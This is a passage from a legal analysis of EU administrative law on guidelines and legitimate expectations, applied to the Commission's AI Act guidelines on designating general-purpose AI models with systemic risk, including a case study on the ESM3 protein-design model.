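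So Intel got the scrutiny that Petit wanted because of what the Commission had written in its decision, not because of the 2009 paper. In *Google Shopping*, decided in September 2024, the Court of Justice repeated that the Commission does not have to apply the test in every case of abuse. Under these judgments, a company that relies on the paper alone has a weak argument, but it has a much better one if the Commission has used the paper's analysis and made mistakes.

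In March 2023 the Commission amended the paper to say, among other things, that conduct harming a less efficient competitor can also deserve attention. In August 2024 it published draft guidelines intended to replace the paper. Self-limitation allows such changes, and they have made a claim based on the 2009 wording even harder for conduct that the Commission examines now.

### Can anyone challenge the guidance itself?

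A company that thinks guidelines are unlawful may want a court to say so before the Commission applies them, but a direct action will usually fail, as Belgium's did in *Belgium v Commission* (2018). Belgium argued that the Commission had no power to issue a recommendation on protecting consumers who gamble online, and that the text was a disguised attempt to harmonise national law. The Court of Justice treated the text as non-binding, but left room for an action against a recommendation that is not genuine, meaning one whose content shows that it was meant to bind. That exception will be hard to apply to a text that consistently uses the language of advice, as this one did.

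Guidelines that cannot be challenged directly in the EU courts can still be challenged through national courts. In *FBF* (2021), the French banking supervisor had announced that it would comply with European Banking Authority guidelines on how banks should design and monitor retail products. A French banking association objected to the guidelines and challenged the announcement in France's highest administrative court. The association could not have challenged the guidelines directly in the EU courts, but the Court of Justice held that a national court could still ask it whether they were valid, because national courts may refer questions about any act of an EU body, binding or not. The Court then examined whether the Authority had stayed within the powers the legislature gave it, and found that it had.

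That route requires a national measure to challenge, and there may be none when the Commission applies its guidelines itself. But a company that sues over an individual decision can argue that the underlying guidelines are unlawful, even if the two-month limit for a direct action has expired. The Court allowed the pipe makers to do this in *Dansk Rørindustri*. The Commission had used the guidelines to set their fines, so the two were directly linked, and the guidelines' legal effects, though limited, were enough to make them open to challenge.

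If a company succeeds with this argument, neither it nor the Commission can rely on the guidelines against the other. The company would therefore have to think carefully before attacking guidelines that are mostly in its favour.

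## When can a company rely on what the Commission has told it?

Self-limitation concerns texts that the Commission addresses to everyone, and the Commission can usually depart from them if it gives good reasons. EU law also protects legitimate expectations. In these cases, a court looks at what the EU institutions led a particular company, or a recognisable group, to believe. The company can win on this ground even if the new policy is lawful and well reasoned, because good reasons for a change don't necessarily justify making those who trusted the old position bear the resulting losses.

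In 2003 the Commission found that a Belgian tax regime was State aid, meaning a benefit from public funds that favours certain companies and that EU law restricts. It had found the opposite in the 1980s. In *Kingdom of Belgium and Forum 187 ASBL v Commission* (2006), the Court of Justice held that the Commission did not have to explain why its assessment had changed, because whether a measure is State aid depends on the objective situation when the Commission decides. An American court applying *Fox* would have started with the missing explanation. The Court of Justice did annul part of the decision, because the Commission had given some companies no time to adjust.

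A company can rely on what the Commission has told it only if it received precise, unconditional and consistent assurances from an authorised source. Its claim will fail if a prudent and alert business could have foreseen the change, and an assurance that contradicts the law will rarely help it. An overriding public interest can defeat the claim even if the company meets all these conditions.

### The farmers who stopped selling milk

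In 1977 the European Community, the EU's predecessor, began paying farmers a premium if they stopped selling milk for a fixed period. A Dutch farmer named Mulder accepted and delivered no milk for five years. In 1984, before that period ended, the Council introduced milk quotas and a levy on anything a farmer sold above them. Each farmer's quota depended on deliveries in a reference year, and the Netherlands chose 1983. Mulder had delivered nothing that year, so he got no quota and in practice could not go back to selling milk.

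The Court ruled for the farmer in *Mulder v Minister van Landbouw en Visserij* (1988). As it later summarised the ruling in *J. M. Mulder and others and Otto Heinemann v Council* (1992), a farmer who stops production voluntarily cannot expect to resume under the old conditions or to escape new market rules. But the Community had encouraged these farmers to stop for a limited time in the general interest, so they could expect it not to impose later restrictions that affected them specifically because they had accepted its offer. The Court declared the quota rules invalid because they gave such farmers no quota.

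Mulder's assurance came from the offer of a temporary stop, although nobody had promised him a quota. *Mulder* is therefore much more useful to a company that changed its conduct at an institution's invitation than to one that merely disliked a later rule. In *Hauer v Council and Commission* (1998), other milk producers complained that the institutions had not restored quota withdrawn under a "temporary" scheme. They lost because the withdrawal had been tied from the start to the duration of the levy system, so the institutions had never led them to expect the quota back.

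### How definite must an assurance be?

Most claims fail because the institution did not say anything definite enough. The Nordic Procurement Enforcement Legal Research Project's *Legitimate expectations* includes extracts from a procurement case brought by TEA-CEGOS. The Commission had awarded the bidder a contract on condition that it prove it had no conflict with the exclusion rules, but later refused to sign. The General Court held that a conditional award was not a precise assurance that the Commission would sign whatever happened. When Deloitte relied on how the Commission had handled other tenders, the court held that even a proven practice in other procedures gave Deloitte no assurance.

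A company cannot rely on a preliminary view either. Lexxion's *Legitimate Expectations and the “Right” to State Aid* quotes a 2021 judgment about a 2004 letter in which the Commission commented on a draft support scheme. The Commission did not know the scheme's exact terms when it wrote the letter, and the government adopted the scheme only the following year. The Court of Justice agreed that the letter could not create a legitimate expectation. A company that asks a regulator about a product still in development has the same problem, since the final product may differ from the one it described.

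Reservations in a Commission statement usually weaken a company's claim to rely on it, but a dispute over Spanish tax law shows that they do not always defeat the claim. Spain let companies that bought shares in foreign firms deduct goodwill from their taxable profits over time. Goodwill is roughly the amount by which the price exceeds the value of the firm's assets. Members of the European Parliament asked the Commission whether the deduction was State aid, and its two answers appear in the General Court's *Deutsche Telekom AG v European Commission* (2018). In January 2006 the Commission wrote that it could "confirm" that the rules were not State aid. A month later it wrote more guardedly that they did not appear to be aid on the information it then had, and that it would investigate any information to the contrary.

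The Commission did investigate, after a complaint from Deutsche Telekom, and decided in 2009 that the scheme was unlawful aid. Yet it accepted that its two answers had given companies precise, unconditional and consistent assurances, so it let them go on deducting goodwill for shares they had bought before 21 December 2007, when it published its decision to open the investigation. Deutsche Telekom, whose Spanish rival Telefónica had used the scheme when it bought the mobile operator O2, argued that the answers had created no legitimate expectation, but the General Court upheld the Commission's decision. Reservations still matter, because the first answer contained none and the companies would have had a much weaker claim if the Commission had given only the second.

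The Commission's 2009 decision, and a similar one in 2011 on purchases outside the EU, then gave the companies something firmer to rely on. In 2014 the Commission tried to treat deductions for shares acquired indirectly, through foreign holding companies, as new and unlawful aid. The Court of Justice ruled against it in June 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice confirms annulment of the Commission decision* (2025), the earlier decisions had expressly protected both direct and indirect purchases. Lexxion's *The Principles of Legal Certainty and Protection of Legitimate Expectations* shows that the judges also relied heavily on legal certainty, because the wording of those decisions was plain. A formal decision in a company's favour is therefore much safer to rely on than an informal statement. But according to Agence Europe's *General Court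 annuls a 2014 Commission decision*, the General Court had noted that the Commission had not shown that its earlier decisions rested on inaccurate information, so a company that obtains a favourable decision on incomplete facts takes a serious risk.

### Who can speak for the Commission?

A company can rely on an assurance only if it comes from a body with power over the matter. In *Schenker* (2013), a group of Austrian freight forwarders had agreed on prices. An Austrian court had declared the arrangement a "minor cartel" under national law in 1996, and a specialist law firm had advised that it was therefore permitted. After the Commission raided companies in the industry in 2007, the Austrian competition authority brought proceedings under both EU and national law. The forwarders replied that they had acted in good faith.

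The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Legal advice given by a law firm* (2013) rejects both grounds for reliance. A lawyer's advice can never create a legitimate expectation, because a lawyer is not the competent authority. National competition authorities cannot create an expectation that conduct is lawful under EU law, because they have no power to decide that it does not infringe that law. In this case the Austrian court had not even considered EU law.

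The advocate general, who advised the Court in the case, had proposed a more lenient rule. Under this rule, according to European Law Blog's *The principle of fault in EU competition law* (2013), a company could have relied on the decision of a national authority or court with power to apply EU competition law, if that body had all the relevant information, its decision was not manifestly wrong and the company acted in good faith. This seems fairer to a business that took a question to the nearest public body, but the Court's stricter rule makes it harder for a national body's mistake to weaken EU law in one country.

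A company may be unable to rely on an assurance from another EU institution. In *Forum 187*, Belgium relied on conclusions in which the Council had supported keeping the Belgian tax regime until the end of 2005. The Court of Justice held that these conclusions expressed a political aspiration and could not bind the Commission in its own field. It also held that companies should have known this, since they are presumed to know the Commission's powers.

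Inside the Commission, formal status matters less than one might expect. The General Court considered this in 2020 in a case about a Spanish tax scheme that made new ships 20–30 percent cheaper. Lexxion's *What is the Value of Informal Commission Communications?* sets out the factors that help decide whether an official speaks for the institution:

- whether the official is generally responsible for the subject;
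- whether the statement is on the department's letterhead;
- whether the official has given television interviews on the department's premises;
- whether the official has described the views as personal;
- whether the authorities have corrected any false impression that the views are official.

The investors relied on a letter signed at the top of the Commission's competition department. The court accepted that such a letter could in principle create an expectation, even for companies that were not its addressees, as long as they knew what it said. But the claim failed because the Commission had written only that the scheme did not discriminate against shipyards in other Member States and that it was not considering further measures "at this stage". A company in regular dialogue with the AI Office would also face the questions of whether a statement could create an expectation and whether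 its contents supported the company's claim. A signed letter answering a specific question would help it far more than an encouraging remark in a meeting.

### Silence and tolerance

The same investors pointed out that the Commission had asked for information about the scheme and then done nothing for some time. The General Court held that this was not an assurance. A regulator may stop pursuing a case because it has other priorities, so its inaction is weak evidence that it considers the conduct lawful.

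Companies have occasionally been able to rely on the Commission's tolerance of a practice. In *Ferriere San Carlo* (1987), the Commission had allowed steelmakers for two years to deliver more than their quotas, then fined a company for doing so. The Court of Justice held that the fine breached the company's legitimate expectation, because the Commission had not individually warned it in good time that the practice was ending.

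The pipe makers in *Dansk Rørindustri* cited that judgment when they objected to the new method of calculating fines. The Court of Justice held that they could not rely on it in competition law, where the Commission's discretion over fines rules out any legitimate expectation about the level of fines or the method of calculating them. The argument also failed on the facts, because the lower court had found that the Commission had not always based fines on sales of the product concerned.

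Some of the pipe makers also invoked *Mulder*, arguing that the Commission had encouraged them to cooperate by offering leniency and could not then change the basis on which they had accepted. The comparison is reasonable, but the leniency notice had described cooperation as only one factor among several in setting a fine. The new method also did not single them out for having cooperated, whereas the milk farmers had lost their quotas because they had accepted the Community's offer.

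The older case, *Ferriere San Carlo*, concerned tolerance of specific conduct under a quota system, while *Dansk Rørindustri* concerned the general level of punishment. A company that has openly done something for years with the Commission's knowledge could still try to rely on *Ferriere San Carlo*, but it would probably lose wherever the Commission has broad discretion to tighten its policy.

### Assurances that contradict the law

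An assurance cannot make an unlawful measure lawful. In State aid, a government must normally notify the Commission and wait for approval before it pays. If it doesn't, the companies it pays can rely only in exceptional circumstances on a legitimate expectation that the aid was lawful.

EU courts sometimes protect people who acted on a mistaken assurance. The Spanish scheme for goodwill was unlawful aid, yet the companies kept their deductions because of what the Commission had told Parliament. EU legislation barred the Commission from ordering repayment if this would breach a general principle of law, such as the protection of legitimate expectations. An institution may withdraw its own unlawful decision retroactively if it acts within a reasonable time, but the Nordic Procurement Enforcement Legal Research Project cites cases in which the courts limited that right to protect someone who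 had relied on the decision. This is more generous than the American rule against estoppel, under which the Merrill brothers and Richmond recovered nothing.

### Time to adjust

Companies that succeed often get a transitional period rather than the permanent benefit of the old policy. *Forum 187* concerned Belgium's tax regime for coordination centres, which handled support services and finance for multinational groups. Belgium calculated the centres' taxable income as a percentage of their costs, excluding staff and financing costs, and exempted them from property tax. Each centre needed a ten-year authorisation, which it could renew without difficulty if it still met the conditions.

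The Commission found in 1984 and 1987 that the regime was not aid, and the Competition Commissioner repeated this in 1990. In 2003, the Commission banned all renewals but let centres keep their benefits until their current authorisations expired, or until the end of 2010 at the latest. A centre that had renewed in 2001 could keep its benefits for almost eight more years, while one whose authorisation expired on the day of the decision lost them immediately.

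The Court of Justice held that the centres could expect enough time to deal with a reversal, even if they had had plenty of warning, as the Commission argued. The decision came about eight months after the opening of the investigation was published, which was too short for businesses that had to reorganise their finances and accounts around a ten-year tax regime. The Commission had not shown any overriding public interest in denying them a transition, and it was hard to see one when it had allowed other centres to continue until 2010. Treating the centres differently also breached the principle of equal treatment.

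The Court protected only centres that had applied for renewal or whose authorisations expired at the time of the decision or shortly afterwards. It also rejected Belgium's claim to a transition period until at least the end of 2005. The Commission had proposed that date in 2001, but the proposal was part of the investigation procedure and Belgium had not accepted it. A company therefore cannot safely assume that it can later enforce an offer made during negotiations.

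Agence Europe's *Commission modifies transitional measures for changing tax system* (2007) reports that the Commission eventually extended the regime to the end of 2005 anyway, for centres whose authorisations had expired since the 2003 decision. The extension was retrospective, so some centres gained nearly three extra years of favourable tax treatment for a period that had already passed.

### Annulment, fines and damages

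A court can annul a decision that breaches a legitimate expectation, or only the part that causes the breach, as in *Forum 187*. It can declare legislation invalid, as in *Mulder*. An expectation can also protect a company from a fine without making its conduct lawful. The Court accepted in *Schenker* that national authorities may, in exceptional cases, have to refrain from fining a company for this reason (quoted in Sanchez-Graells, 2013, *CJEU gives blow to competition lawyers*).

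Damages are harder to get. When an institution makes economic policy choices through legislation, a claimant must show a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protects individuals. In a field with wide discretion, a breach is sufficiently serious only if the institution manifestly and gravely disregarded the limits on its powers. The loss must also exceed the normal economic risks of the business.

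Mulder and his fellow claimants only partly met this test. After the 1988 ruling, the Council gave farmers in their position a quota of 60 percent of their earlier deliveries. The Court of Justice struck that down too in 1990, because the 40 percent cut was more than double the largest cut imposed on other producers. In 1992 the Court awarded damages for the original exclusion, because the Community had completely ignored a clearly defined group without citing any higher public interest. It refused damages for the 60 percent rule because that rule had let the farmers return to work, and the Council had tried to balance their interests against those of other producers in a fragile market.

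For the period of total exclusion, the Court awarded the farmers the income they would have earned with a proper quota, minus their income from milk and anything they earned or could have earned from other work. A company that has relied on an assurance therefore still has to limit its losses once the institution changes its position.

An institution can also owe damages for how it treats a single company. In *Embassy Limousines* (1998), the European Parliament had encouraged a bidder to take risks beyond the normal ones in a tender, then failed to tell it about an important change in the procedure. The General Court held Parliament liable and did not accept as an excuse that several bodies within Parliament were involved.

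## What do the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI models say about designation?

Self-limitation and legitimate expectations both depend on what an institution wrote, so a provider that wants to hold the Commission to its guidance on AI has to start with the text of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), read together with Articles 51 and 52 of the AI Act. These articles determine which general-purpose AI models count as models with systemic risk. Besides the duties that apply to all providers of general-purpose AI models, providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft.

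### Three ways into the class

A model belongs to the systemic-risk class if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The July 2026 amendments left that figure unchanged, as the European Commission's updated text of Article 51 shows. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the figure or of learning that it will. In the notification, the provider may try to rebut the presumption by arguing that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk.

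Providers estimate the compute themselves, following an annex to the Guidelines. If a provider generates 100 private samples of training data with a model and keeps the best ten, it should count the compute for all 100. It can leave out safety tests and failed experiments. The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30 percent, so a provider whose estimate falls just short of 10^25 may have passed it.

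The Commission can also designate a model if it finds that the model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" high-impact capabilities, judged by the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts. Such designation is mainly useful for capable models that fall below the compute threshold. For example, developers can train a small model on the outputs of a much larger one, a technique called distillation. They don't have to count the compute used to train the larger model, so a distilled model can be very capable and still stay well below 10^25.

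Article 52(1), in the European Commission's updated text of the Act, lets the Commission designate a model "presenting systemic risks of which it has not been notified". The Guidelines describe this power more narrowly, as applying where a provider has breached its duty to notify.

| Route | What triggers it | When the extra duties start | How the provider can contest it with the Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
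| High-impact capabilities | The model has them (presumed above 10^25 FLOP) | When the model meets this condition | Arguments in the notification |
| Designation under Annex XIII | The Commission finds equivalent capabilities or impact | When the Commission informs the provider | Request for reassessment after six months |
| Designation of an unnotified model | The provider failed to notify when it had to | From when the model had high-impact capabilities, even if that was before the decision | The Guidelines describe no procedure |

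A provider that requests reassessment must give "objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation decision", so it can't simply argue that the Commission was wrong from the start. It has to make that argument in court, where the usual two-month limit will have expired well before the six months are up. The Commission must take a request into account but may decide not to reassess the model.

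### The Annex XIII criteria

Annex XIII, as the legislature adopted it in 2024, lists seven criteria:

- the number of parameters, which are the values a model learns during training;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or substitutes for it such as the estimated cost, time or energy use of training;
- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state of the art for each;
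- benchmarks and evaluations of what the model can do, including its autonomy, its scalability and the tools it can use;
- whether the model has a high impact on the EU's internal market because of its reach;
- the number of registered end users.

The annex presumes a high impact through reach once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. This presumption covers only one criterion, and a recital (an explanatory passage) in the Act calls for an "overall assessment" of the criteria, according to *Chapter V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the provisions. Having 5,000 or 10,000 business customers therefore doesn't by itself determine whether a provider is in the class.

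Five of the criteria describe the model and two describe how widely people use it. Neither the annex nor the recital explains what should happen when the two groups conflict, as they would for a mediocre model with millions of users. The Act's definition of systemic risk seems to favour that model's provider, because it covers only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. The Commission relies on this definition in paragraph 34 of the Guidelines, which accepts that a provider can rebut the presumption by showing that its model lacks such capabilities.

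Article 51 allows designation for capabilities *or* impact. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), an earlier set of questions and answers, described systemic risks as coming from the most advanced models or from others with "an equivalent impact". That suggests wide use might be enough for designation. The Commission did not resolve the point in the Guidelines.

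### What the Commission stated firmly

In paragraph 9, the European Commission describes the Guidelines as "not binding for providers". The consultation draft had called them "non-binding" without saying for whom. The final wording fits the case law on self-limitation better because it leaves open whether the Commission has limited its own discretion. The Commission's web pages still use the broader phrase "not legally binding".

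In paragraph 9 the Commission also undertakes to base its "enforcement action" on the Guidelines, but this phrase probably does not cover designation. The Commission said in paragraph 115 that it could not take any enforcement action before August 2026, but in paragraph 107 that it could designate models from August 2025, so it evidently did not regard designation as enforcement. A provider would do better to rely on the other half of the sentence in paragraph 9, where the Commission describes the Guidelines as its "interpretation and application of the AI Act", a description broad enough to include designation. In the same paragraph, the Commission also warns that a case-by-case assessment "will always be necessary".

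Paragraph 36 contains the clearest procedural promises. Before the Commission rejects a provider's attempt to rebut the presumption, it will send the provider a draft of the decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. It will also give reasons for its final decision. The Commission did not repeat these promises in the paragraphs on designation. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives anyone whom an individual decision would adversely affect the right to a hearing, to their file and to reasons, so a provider facing designation would still have these rights. But the guidelines do not specifically promise it a draft of the decision.

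In paragraph 40 the Commission says that a provider cannot get a model out of the class by arguing that its safety measures have made the model safe enough. The Commission reasons that such a model still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and reducing. Otherwise a provider could use its safeguards to escape the rules that require it to maintain them. The Commission was slightly more cautious in a later FAQ on its AI Act Service Desk, a help site for companies. It answered "Generally, no" to the question of whether safety measures can take a model out of the class.

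According to the same FAQ, the Commission does not expect a provider that trained its model with less than 10^25 FLOP to notify the model or comply with the safety and security obligations unless the Commission has designated the model. Under Article 51, however, a model with high-impact capabilities is classified as having systemic risk whatever its training compute. Paragraph 46 of the Guidelines adds that a provider's extra duties after an Annex XIII designation start only when the Commission informs it of the decision. Together, the FAQ and paragraph 46 suggest that a provider below the compute threshold can wait for the Commission to act and won't face extra duties for the period before that.

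### When is a model general-purpose at all?

The Commission can designate only general-purpose AI models. Under paragraph 17 of the Guidelines, a model should count as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (including speech and computer code) or generate images or video from text.

The Commission calls this an "indicative criterion", and paragraph 20 allows exceptions in both directions. A model that meets the criterion is not general-purpose if it can perform only a narrow range of tasks. The Guidelines give the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that only transcribes speech. A model that falls short of the criterion is general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks. A small provider whose model is below 10^23 FLOP therefore has some assurance that it is not general-purpose, unless the model is unusually versatile.

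Designation matters most for models trained with between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP. The Commission will normally regard them as general-purpose, but the Act does not presume that they have high-impact capabilities.

In April 2025 the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* proposed 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of the final figure of 10^23, for models that could generate text or images. The Commission had based this on the amount of compute developers typically used to train models with a billion parameters, a size mentioned in the Act's recitals. It later decided that several of its examples were unrepresentative because universities and non-profit organisations had trained those models purely for research. Without them, the typical amount was about 10^23.

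The draft also contained a rebuttable presumption that a model above the figure was general-purpose, and a matching one that a model below it was not. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the two texts, points out that the final version no longer mentions presumptions for this purpose. This makes little practical difference to a provider above the figure, which still has to explain why its model is an exception. A provider below it has lost more, because it could have relied on a presumption in its favour under the draft and now has only an indication.

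The final text is also worse for developers of coding models. In the draft, the Commission used a model trained only on code as an example of one that might fall outside the rules, because it considered coding a narrow set of tasks. It later dropped that example and added a footnote explaining that text includes code. A coding model might still qualify as an exception, but its developer can no longer cite the Commission's example.

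The Commission also changed its view of what counts as one model. It had proposed to treat a model as new if its provider modified it using more than a third of the relevant compute figure. In the final text, everything the same provider develops from one large initial training run is the same model, even if the provider sells it under a new name. The Commission designates models rather than individual releases, so on its reading a designation should cover later versions built on the same training run. If the provider starts a new run, the Commission would presumably need a new decision to designate the resulting model, unless that model exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

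### What the Commission kept open

The Commission warns providers in several passages that its current approach may not be permanent. In paragraph 16 it admits that training compute is an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, and says its approach may change as technology and the market evolve. It adds in a footnote that it may later use benchmarks to decide whether a model is general-purpose.

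In paragraph 38, the Commission ties high-impact capabilities to the most advanced models of the day rather than to a fixed level, so the standard rises as those models improve. If a model passes 10^25 FLOP but lags far behind the best models, its provider has a good case for rebutting the presumption that it has high-impact capabilities, and the Commission undertakes in paragraph 39 to consider benchmark scores as well as compute. The moving standard should also affect designation, which requires capabilities or an impact *equivalent* to those of the leading models. An older model below 10^25 FLOP becomes harder to designate for its capabilities as newer ones overtake it, though its impact may grow if it gains users.

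A provider that rebuts the presumption gets only limited security. Under paragraph 42, its extra duties end when the Commission tells the provider that it has accepted its arguments. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, or if the Commission turns out to have relied on incomplete or misleading information, and the Commission may then reverse its decision. The Commission also expressly reserves the right to designate the same model later under Annex XIII. This makes some sense, because a model without the most advanced capabilities may later gain a very large number of users. But the Commission did not limit the reservation to such cases, so on its face it would also cover a change of mind on the same facts.

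In paragraph 116, the Commission reserves the right to amend or withdraw the Guidelines. It will review them when experience, new technology or court judgments make this necessary. It invites providers, researchers and others to respond to future consultations but does not promise to hold one before changing the text. FSOC made a stronger commitment in its 2019 rule on public comment.

### Five paragraphs on designation

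The Commission discusses designation in five paragraphs of the Guidelines, 43 to 47, compared with ten for rebuttal. These five mostly restate the Act. They cover who can start the process, the two kinds of designation, when the duties begin and how to request reassessment. On the test for designation, the Commission writes only that it may designate a model if it concludes, based on the Annex XIII criteria, that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

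The guidelines do not rank the criteria, explain what each is for, define an equivalent impact or set figures for an initial screening. FSOC explained the purpose of its categories and set such figures in 2012, and MetLife won its case against FSOC partly because of those explanations. A provider that the Commission designated under Annex XIII would have no comparable explanation to quote. *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, observes that the Commission refrained from giving an exhaustive list or methodology for determining systemic risk.

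The Commission had ordered research that might have filled the gap. Between September 2024 and June 2025, its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, coordinated a pool of experts on how to classify AI models. In October 2025 the Centre published six external studies from this work, including one that proposes a way to identify high-impact capabilities and another on a model's reach as a criterion for systemic risk. The Centre reports that the work informed the Guidelines and expects the findings to inform further policy. The studies may help a provider guess how officials think about reach, but the Commission has not adopted their methods as its own, and they are not a statement of how it will use its power.

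The Service Desk FAQ adds one substantive point, in an answer about AI agents (systems that can act on their environment as well as produce text). The European Commission wrote that a model's level of autonomy or its use of tools "can be decisive" in designation. Both factors belong to one Annex XIII criterion, on benchmarks and evaluations, so part of a single criterion may decide the outcome. The Commission does not say how much autonomy would lead to designation, and it calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary", so the statement is more useful as a warning to developers of agents than as a commitment that others can rely on.

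### The position in December 2026

The Guidelines do not appear to have changed since July 2025. The European Commission's publication page dates them to 18 July 2025 and showed no later version in May 2026. *EU AI Act News* (2026), an update from the law firm Mayer Brown, dates them to 28 April 2026 in one passage and 18 July 2026 in another, but its description matches the 2025 text. The April date may be that of an updated web page, and the July date is exactly a year after the correct one.

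The cover page of the July 2025 document refers to approving the content of a "draft" communication. A company cannot rely on a text clearly marked as a draft, as *Dansk Rørindustri* shows, but that objection would be weak here because the Commission has published the text in all 24 official languages. In *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission also says that it "has issued" the Guidelines and that they "will guide enforcement". The text needs some updating, since it still mentions the power to give a code of practice general validity, which the legislature removed in July 2026.

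The Commission has told providers to send requests for reassessment through EU SEND, its secure document platform, but it does not appear to have announced any designation under Article 52(4). In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission describes technical dialogues with providers as its "first tool of choice" for assessing compliance, and formal powers as the next step if dialogue falls short. The document does not mention designation.

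Article 52(6) also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. No list appears to be public. It should include models that entered the class through notification as well as designated ones, so the lack of designations does not explain its absence. Without the list, a provider cannot easily tell which of its competitors' models are in the class, which makes it harder to show that the Commission has treated similar models differently. The provider also has no past designations from which to work out how the Commission weighs the Annex XIII criteria.

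## Could the Commission designate a model that its guidelines seem to exclude?

The Commission does not appear to have used its Annex XIII power yet, so no court has considered how far the Guidelines protect a provider. The nearest precedents come from two other EU laws. The Digital Services Act (DSA) imposes extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes duties on "gatekeepers", large companies that other businesses depend on to reach their customers.

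The Commission makes designations under both laws. It announced on 31 August 2026, in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, that it had designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. That decision concerned the service rather than the models behind it, and the Commission based it on the number of users the service had declared.

### Designations under the sister laws

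After the Commission designated ByteDance, which owns TikTok, as a gatekeeper in September 2023, the company argued that the Commission had breached the principle of equal treatment by accepting "qualitative" arguments from other companies but not from ByteDance. The EU General Court rejected this in *Bytedance Ltd v European Commission* (2024), holding that the Commission must assess each case individually and does not have to follow its earlier decisions on other companies. ByteDance had also cited only decisions about other kinds of service, without explaining why they were comparable.

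The fashion retailer Zalando relied partly on legal certainty. The DSA allows the Commission to adopt a delegated act on how to count users, but the Commission had not done so. According to A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission*, the General Court held in 2025 that the lack of one did not make the rules on counting users unlawfully uncertain. The court also considered it irrelevant that the DMA contains more detailed instructions for a similar count. eucrim's *GC* reports that the court also dismissed Zalando's equal treatment arguments and that Zalando appealed.

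Amazon argued that the DSA's threshold itself breached the Charter of Fundamental Rights, including the right to equal treatment. It did not dispute that its store met the threshold. In *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025), the EU General Court allowed Amazon to raise this argument because the Commission had applied the threshold when it designated the store, but the court dismissed the action. Amazon said it intended to appeal, according to AFP's *EU court confirms Amazon subject to bloc's digital rules* (2025).

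These defeats are less discouraging for AI providers than they look. ByteDance relied on earlier decisions and Amazon challenged the legislation itself, so neither judgment settles what happens when the Commission departs from its own guidelines. *Dansk Rørindustri* gives companies a much stronger claim when they rely on published rules than when they rely on a series of past decisions. The DSA and DMA designations also started from numerical thresholds. Under Annex XIII, the Commission has to weigh seven criteria, most of which have no threshold, so the reasons it gives matter more.

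### A protein model that cannot write

The company EvolutionaryScale offers ESM3, a family of AI models for designing proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's description, such as a stretch of its amino acid sequence, and the model predicts the rest. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue that the Commission should designate ESM3 because it could make biological weapons easier to develop.

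Qureshi and colleagues put the model's training compute at 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, about ten times the 10^23 figure in paragraph 17 of the Guidelines. They attribute this to the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters and which anyone can download, but that is almost certainly a mistake. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (small units of training data). With the 771 billion tokens they report, this gives about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP for the smallest version, well below 10^23. Their figure fits the largest version much better. That version has 98 billion parameters, and users can reach it only through the company's online service, which filters requests for safety.

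The largest version therefore meets the compute part of the Commission's criterion for general-purpose models, while the downloadable one probably doesn't. Both generate proteins, so neither meets the other part, which requires a model to generate language, or images or video from text.

EvolutionaryScale's best argument would come from paragraph 19, where the Commission explained that it chose language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and "no other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities". The Commission also gave a model trained to simulate weather or physical systems as an example of a model that isn't general-purpose. The company could add that other biological models, such as AlphaFold, don't work in human language either, and ask why the Commission had singled out ESM3.

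The Commission would reply that its criterion is only indicative and that paragraph 20 allows exceptions for models that can perform a wide range of tasks. ESM3 can generate protein sequences, predict structures and identify what proteins do, among other things. The Commission could also point out that Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as an input and output type, and that a recital in the Act lists help with developing weapons among the systemic risks. The annex supports the Commission less than it seems to, though, because a general language model may also handle biological sequences, so the legislature could have mentioned them without meaning to cover models that handle only those sequences.

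Paragraph 20 would probably protect the Commission from the charge that it had ignored its Guidelines. The Commission would still have to explain why it treats protein design as a wide range of tasks but weather modelling as a narrow one. The Act poses a harder problem because it requires "significant generality" without saying whether a model can have it within a single field. Qureshi and colleagues note a recital under which models with at least a billion parameters, trained on large amounts of data in a certain way, should count as general. Even the smallest ESM3 model has that many parameters. But the next recital gives models that handle text, audio, images or video as examples of generality.

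The Commission would also have to show that ESM3's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced general-purpose models. ESM3 is a leading model for protein design, and Annex XIII refers to the state of the art for each type of input and output, so the Commission could try to compare it with other protein models. The evidence that ESM3 is dangerous is fairly weak. Qureshi and colleagues judge that it could ease four of the seven steps towards a biological attack, but they call these ratings subjective and did not test them. They also cite researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk.

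If the Commission designated ESM3 under the present Guidelines, a court would more likely than not annul the decision, mainly because of the Act's definition. EvolutionaryScale could also quote paragraph 19 as the Commission's own reading of that definition.

### Can the Commission simply rewrite the Guidelines?

Qureshi and colleagues suggest that the Commission could drop the language requirement or adopt a test for generality within a specialised field. They write that the Commission could make either change on its own because the Guidelines are non-binding.

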